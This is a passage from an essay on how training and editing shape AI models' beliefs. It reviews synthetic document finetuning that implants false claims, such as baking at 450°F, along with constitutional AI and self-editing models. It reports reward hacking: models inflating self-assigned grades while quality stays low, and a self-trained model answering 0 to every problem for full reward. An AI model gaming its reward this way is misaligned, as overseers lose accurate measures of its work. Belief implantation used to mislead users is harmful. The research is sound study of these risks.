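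The model's own limitations may explain some of the poor results after editing. It had not learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean, so its beliefs were inconsistent before anyone edited them. It may also have memorized each person's school and job separately, in which case it had no general link between them that an edit could use. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

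Their main objection is more general. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and posttraining uses a fixed set of human judgments, so neither requires a model to revise its beliefs as the world changes. There is therefore little reason to expect a model to revise its beliefs rationally when an edit raises the probability of a few words. An edit also lacks the source and context that people use to decide whether to believe something and what else to conclude from it.

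Even a rational believer who changes one belief sometimes would not know which others to change. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, for example, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else. An inconsistency after an edit therefore does not always mean that the editing method failed.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a method that supplies many of the related beliefs along with the fact. It is called synthetic document finetuning, and it has four steps:

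1. Researchers describe a world in which a false claim is true. For the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then revises them.
3. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts, so that the trained model does not keep bringing up the claim.
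4. They train the target model to predict all this text, much as in pretraining.

The documents cost about $80 per claim. The researchers used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time. They compared the method with persuasive system prompts and with AlphaEdit, a newer method that, like ROME, rewrites individual associations. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to the egregious one that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

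AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompts and documents both affected what the models did in related tasks. For example, a model trained on the baking documents used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. Training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well on tasks that only involved it indirectly.

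When another model argued against the false claim for four turns, prompted models often abandoned it, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and tried to win the argument. The researchers also told a trained Qwen3-32B to think critically about its answer and look for contradictions, and gave it up to about 1,200 tokens to do so. This had almost no effect on how often it affirmed the false claims. In one case it mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice and still chose 450°F.

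Egregious claims were less firmly implanted. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the mistake in a text. The researchers also implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe a claim that a probe detects, since the probe may be picking up on an oddity of the documents.

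### Whether this is editing or persuasion

Slocum and colleagues class their method as knowledge editing, but it resembles persuasion in some ways. It works through text, and it works better when the documents are consistent with the story they support. It also depends on what the model already believes. Implanting a false answer was more successful when the model had assigned that answer a higher probability beforehand, and this prior probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

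However, features that should matter to anyone weighing testimony had little effect on the models. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none, and this made no clear difference. The documents' realism also mattered much less than how directly they stated the claim. Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, so models may have some ability to weigh sources, but it had little effect here.

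In one test, telling a model in the prompt that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles lowered its belief in the implanted claims only slightly. The prompt did not specify which belief was false, but it came with a question about the implanted claim, so someone who had merely been persuaded by forged documents would have good reason to reconsider.

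Synthetic document finetuning can be classed as direct editing because of its aim, even though it uses the model's ordinary way of learning from text. The researchers would have produced the same kind of documents whether or not the claim was true, so what the model came to believe depended on their choice of claim, not on how hot an oven should be. This argument is an inference from the experiments. It is a better reason than the fact that the model never decided whether to believe the documents, since that is equally true of pretraining, where the model acquired most of its true beliefs. In terms of Lackey's distinction, ROME bypasses the model's capacity to respond to evidence, while synthetic documents exploit it.

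### Critique against written principles

Training can also start from what the model itself writes. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic introduced a method that turns self-critique into training data. *Constitutional AI* (2022) calls the list of principles that guides the critique a constitution. TDWI (2026) describes two phases, which come to five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt, such as a request for something harmful.
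2. It criticizes its answer in light of the principles and revises it, possibly several times.
3. Developers train it on the final revisions, so that it gives better answers from the start.
4. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a model that applies the principles judges which answer is better.
5. These judgments train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

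Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, an earlier account of the method, reports that training a model on its own judgments, with no human labels for harmfulness, made it more helpful and less harmful than training on human ratings did.

The principles were mostly about conduct, but the same procedure could change how a model forms beliefs. Suppose a principle required the model to trace a program before stating what the program outputs. The model would criticize answers it had guessed, revise them by tracing the program, and then train on the revisions. If this worked, it would later trace programs without a reminder. This change in how it forms beliefs would last, whereas the model has to read and follow a rule in a memory file each time.

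According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude now uses its constitution to write many kinds of training data, including texts that help it learn the constitution and conversations where the constitution might apply. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) adds that these data include rankings of responses. Earlier versions of the constitution listed separate rules, while the January 2026 version explains the reasons behind them. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that they want Claude to understand this reasoning and ideally agree with it.

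Training a model on a narrow rule might also teach it something broader that its developers didn't intend. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this was not in the person's interest, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The same could happen with beliefs. A model that developers train to hedge one kind of answer might become timid in general.

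### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, give the model more of the work. They compare their method, SEAL, to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the textbook. It has two loops, one inside the other:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which here is a list of things that follow from the passage.
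2. The researchers train a copy of the model on the passage and this list.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. They repeat this with several self-edits and find the one that led to the best answers.
5. They train the original model to write self-edits like that one, then start again with new passages.

The inner loop (steps 2 and 3) puts the content of a passage into the model's weights. The outer loop teaches the model to write notes it can learn from. A self-edit passes on what a text contains instead of installing a belief that someone chose in advance, so it is not direct editing, despite its name.

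The table shows how well Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about passages that were no longer in its context, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
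| The passage and its own notes, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, but training on notes about its implications helped a great deal. This fits what went wrong with the edits in Hase's experiment, which changed one fact without updating its consequences. After two rounds of practice, the small model learned about as much from its own notes as from those of the much larger GPT-4.1, and it learned more from its own when it trained on 200 passages together.

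In another test, a tiny model had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It chose how to vary the examples for its own training, how large each change to its weights should be and how many times to go through the data. After practice, its choices led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time, up from 20%. The test was small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles that the researchers knew the model could solve with the right settings.

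SEAL does not protect what the model already knows. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though it never forgot them completely. A successor, *STABLE* (2025), adds a gate that estimates how much each self-edit would make the model forget, and rejects or scales down those that would cause too much forgetting.

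A more basic limitation is that SEAL rewards a model for remembering a passage, not for judging whether it is true, so it improves the model's learning but not necessarily its judgment. If a passage stated that cakes bake at 450°F and the questions came from the same passage, the best self-edit would be the one that best taught the mistake.

### When a model grades itself

SEAL needs someone to supply questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, which would let it learn from texts that don't come with questions. Other methods go further and use the model's own judgments to set its reward, which can fail badly.

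Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to classify movie reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarize news stories. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement that determines a reward instead of doing the task. The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

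It is easy to see why the third condition invites trouble. If honest work earns an average reward of at most r, which is less than 1, and a model can always give itself a grade of 1, then inflating its grade earns at least

1 − r

more each time, however bad the answer is. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized news stories in this condition, its grades rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, quality was about 0.20. (The measure was word overlap with a reference summary, so even a good summary can score low.)

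The reward caused only part of the inflation. On summaries, the model's grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.55 even when they did not set the reward, and by about 0.92 when they did. On movie reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grades set the reward. Mistral-7B still answered 75% of arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may pursue both sources of reward, but the grades did not reward correct arithmetic, so Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

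A less obvious way for a model to reward itself is by agreement among its answers. In Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, each round of training had four steps:

1. A model specialized in mathematics writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, software finds the most common answer.
3. Each solution that reaches this answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
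4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

The self-trained model's accuracy on new competition problems peaked at about twice its level before training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. With the third, it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. By the end, the self-trained model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

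Both the gains and the collapse follow from the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer drives its probability toward 1, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to the second problem the other 70% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will always get the first problem right and the second one wrong, raising its average accuracy from 45% to 50%. This training reinforces the model's strongest tendencies, which helps as long as most of them are good. But the easiest way for a model to agree with itself is to give the same answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward.

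*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after more than 800 steps of this training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Every attempt ended in 0 and so earned full reward. Agolli's warning about rewarding agreement between conclusions and self-assessments applies here too, since a model can reach agreement by making its answers worse.

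Shafayat and colleagues found that they could keep the gains by checking the model on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping when its accuracy began to fall. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar collapse in three other models and proposes a more stable way to reward a model without correct answers. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes its own grading criteria before it answers. Its reward combines how well the answer meets those criteria, how well it meets criteria from outside and whether it has the right format:

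R = αR_outside + βR_self + γR_format

The outside term is meant to reward the model for setting good criteria. If α is 0, no outside judgment of quality remains, and the model can do well by setting itself criteria that are easy to meet.

### Whose control it is

People outside the model make the most important decisions in all of these methods. Anthropic's 2022 paper acknowledges that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles" for a system. In SEAL, the researchers chose the passages, the questions and what counted as an improvement. Zweiger and colleagues call it a step toward "self-directed adaptation", but the model directs only how it studies, not what it studies or why. On this evidence, training looks like something developers do to a model, even when the model supplies the material. This is an inference, since the papers are about methods, not epistemic agency.

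A second argument against the model's control is also an inference. It extends Hieronymi's point that a reward for believing something cannot settle whether it is true. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a reward. The model does not weigh the reward as a consideration, and often nothing in its context mentions it. In Shafayat's experiment, the reward changed the model's answers in the same way whether the favored answer was right or wrong.

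This second argument is weaker than it looks. It shows that a reward is not evidence, but people also often improve through practice without gaining reasons. Campbell's palate became more accurate through repeated tasting and feedback, and he could not have said what had changed in it. On Olson's account, he controlled the process because he undertook it to form better beliefs. The models played no such part in starting their training.

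Even that requirement may be too strict, because people do not initiate most of what shapes them. Parents and teachers train children to be careful or gullible long before the children have a say, yet we do not conclude that adults have no control over how they form beliefs. A more plausible requirement is that the believer can now assess the process that shaped her and redirect it. The comparison with upbringing is again an inference, but it suggests two things to look for in a model.

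Current models are poor at assessing what training has done to them. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents mostly defended the implanted claims, even when told to scrutinize them. People raised on falsehoods often defend them too, but they can eventually come across independent evidence and give it weight. One of these models already had such evidence, since it knew the usual advice to bake at 350°F, but it dismissed that advice.

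Models have begun to redirect the training process in small ways. In the puzzle experiment, the model chose its training settings. Askell and Carlsmith report that several Claude models contributed to the constitution, which has some influence on how later models turn out. Contributing did not give those models authority over its contents. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct its dispositions, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Askell and Carlsmith argue that this is needed because training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken views or harmful values without recognizing them. The experiments with implanted beliefs support this concern.

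Developers' oversight limits a model's control, but it does not rule out epistemic agency, just as a student can educate herself even if her university has to approve her courses. For example, a model could notice that it often drops an answer when it loses only one of several reasons for it. It could then propose training examples to correct this and ask for a test written by someone else, though its developers could refuse.

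The failures of self-reward also show that a model can have more control over its training without governing its beliefs well. A model that grades itself has more control than one graded on outside questions, but it learns less. Olson's successful learners did not grade themselves. Someone who wants accurate beliefs has a reason to let something other than her own opinion decide whether she has improved, so a model that asked for an outside test would still be exercising control.

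Except when they implant a particular claim, developers control a model's beliefs only indirectly, much as Olson thinks people control their own. They choose the exercises and the measure of success, then find out what the model has learned. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution.

### Training and the three questions

Direct editing is the clearest case in which the model does not supply the aim, because someone else chooses both the change and the belief. Training on self-written material may aim at greater accuracy, but that aim starts with the developers. SEAL would come closer to Olson's account if the model decided for itself that it needed to learn something, or that the way it took notes was at fault. Zweiger and colleagues imagine a future model that decides when to update its own weights, but their experiments did not test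 this.

Training has the greatest reach of the available methods because it changes the weights. How much of a disposition changes still varies by method. ROME alters one association. SEAL's inner loop adds the content of a passage, while its outer loop changes how the model learns from new passages. The outer loop is the closest match to Campbell's training or the jogger's slower heart. Mistakes can also last when the weights change, and Llama's belief about cakes would still be there in a new chat.

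Accuracy improved most reliably when training included an external check, such as questions about a passage or problems with known answers. Shafayat's model improved for a while without one because its most frequent answers were right often enough. As with self-critique, gains have to be weighed against losses, which in training can include unrelated earlier knowledge. A model that learns one new passage but forgets two earlier ones has become less accurate overall, even if it does well on a test of the new passage.
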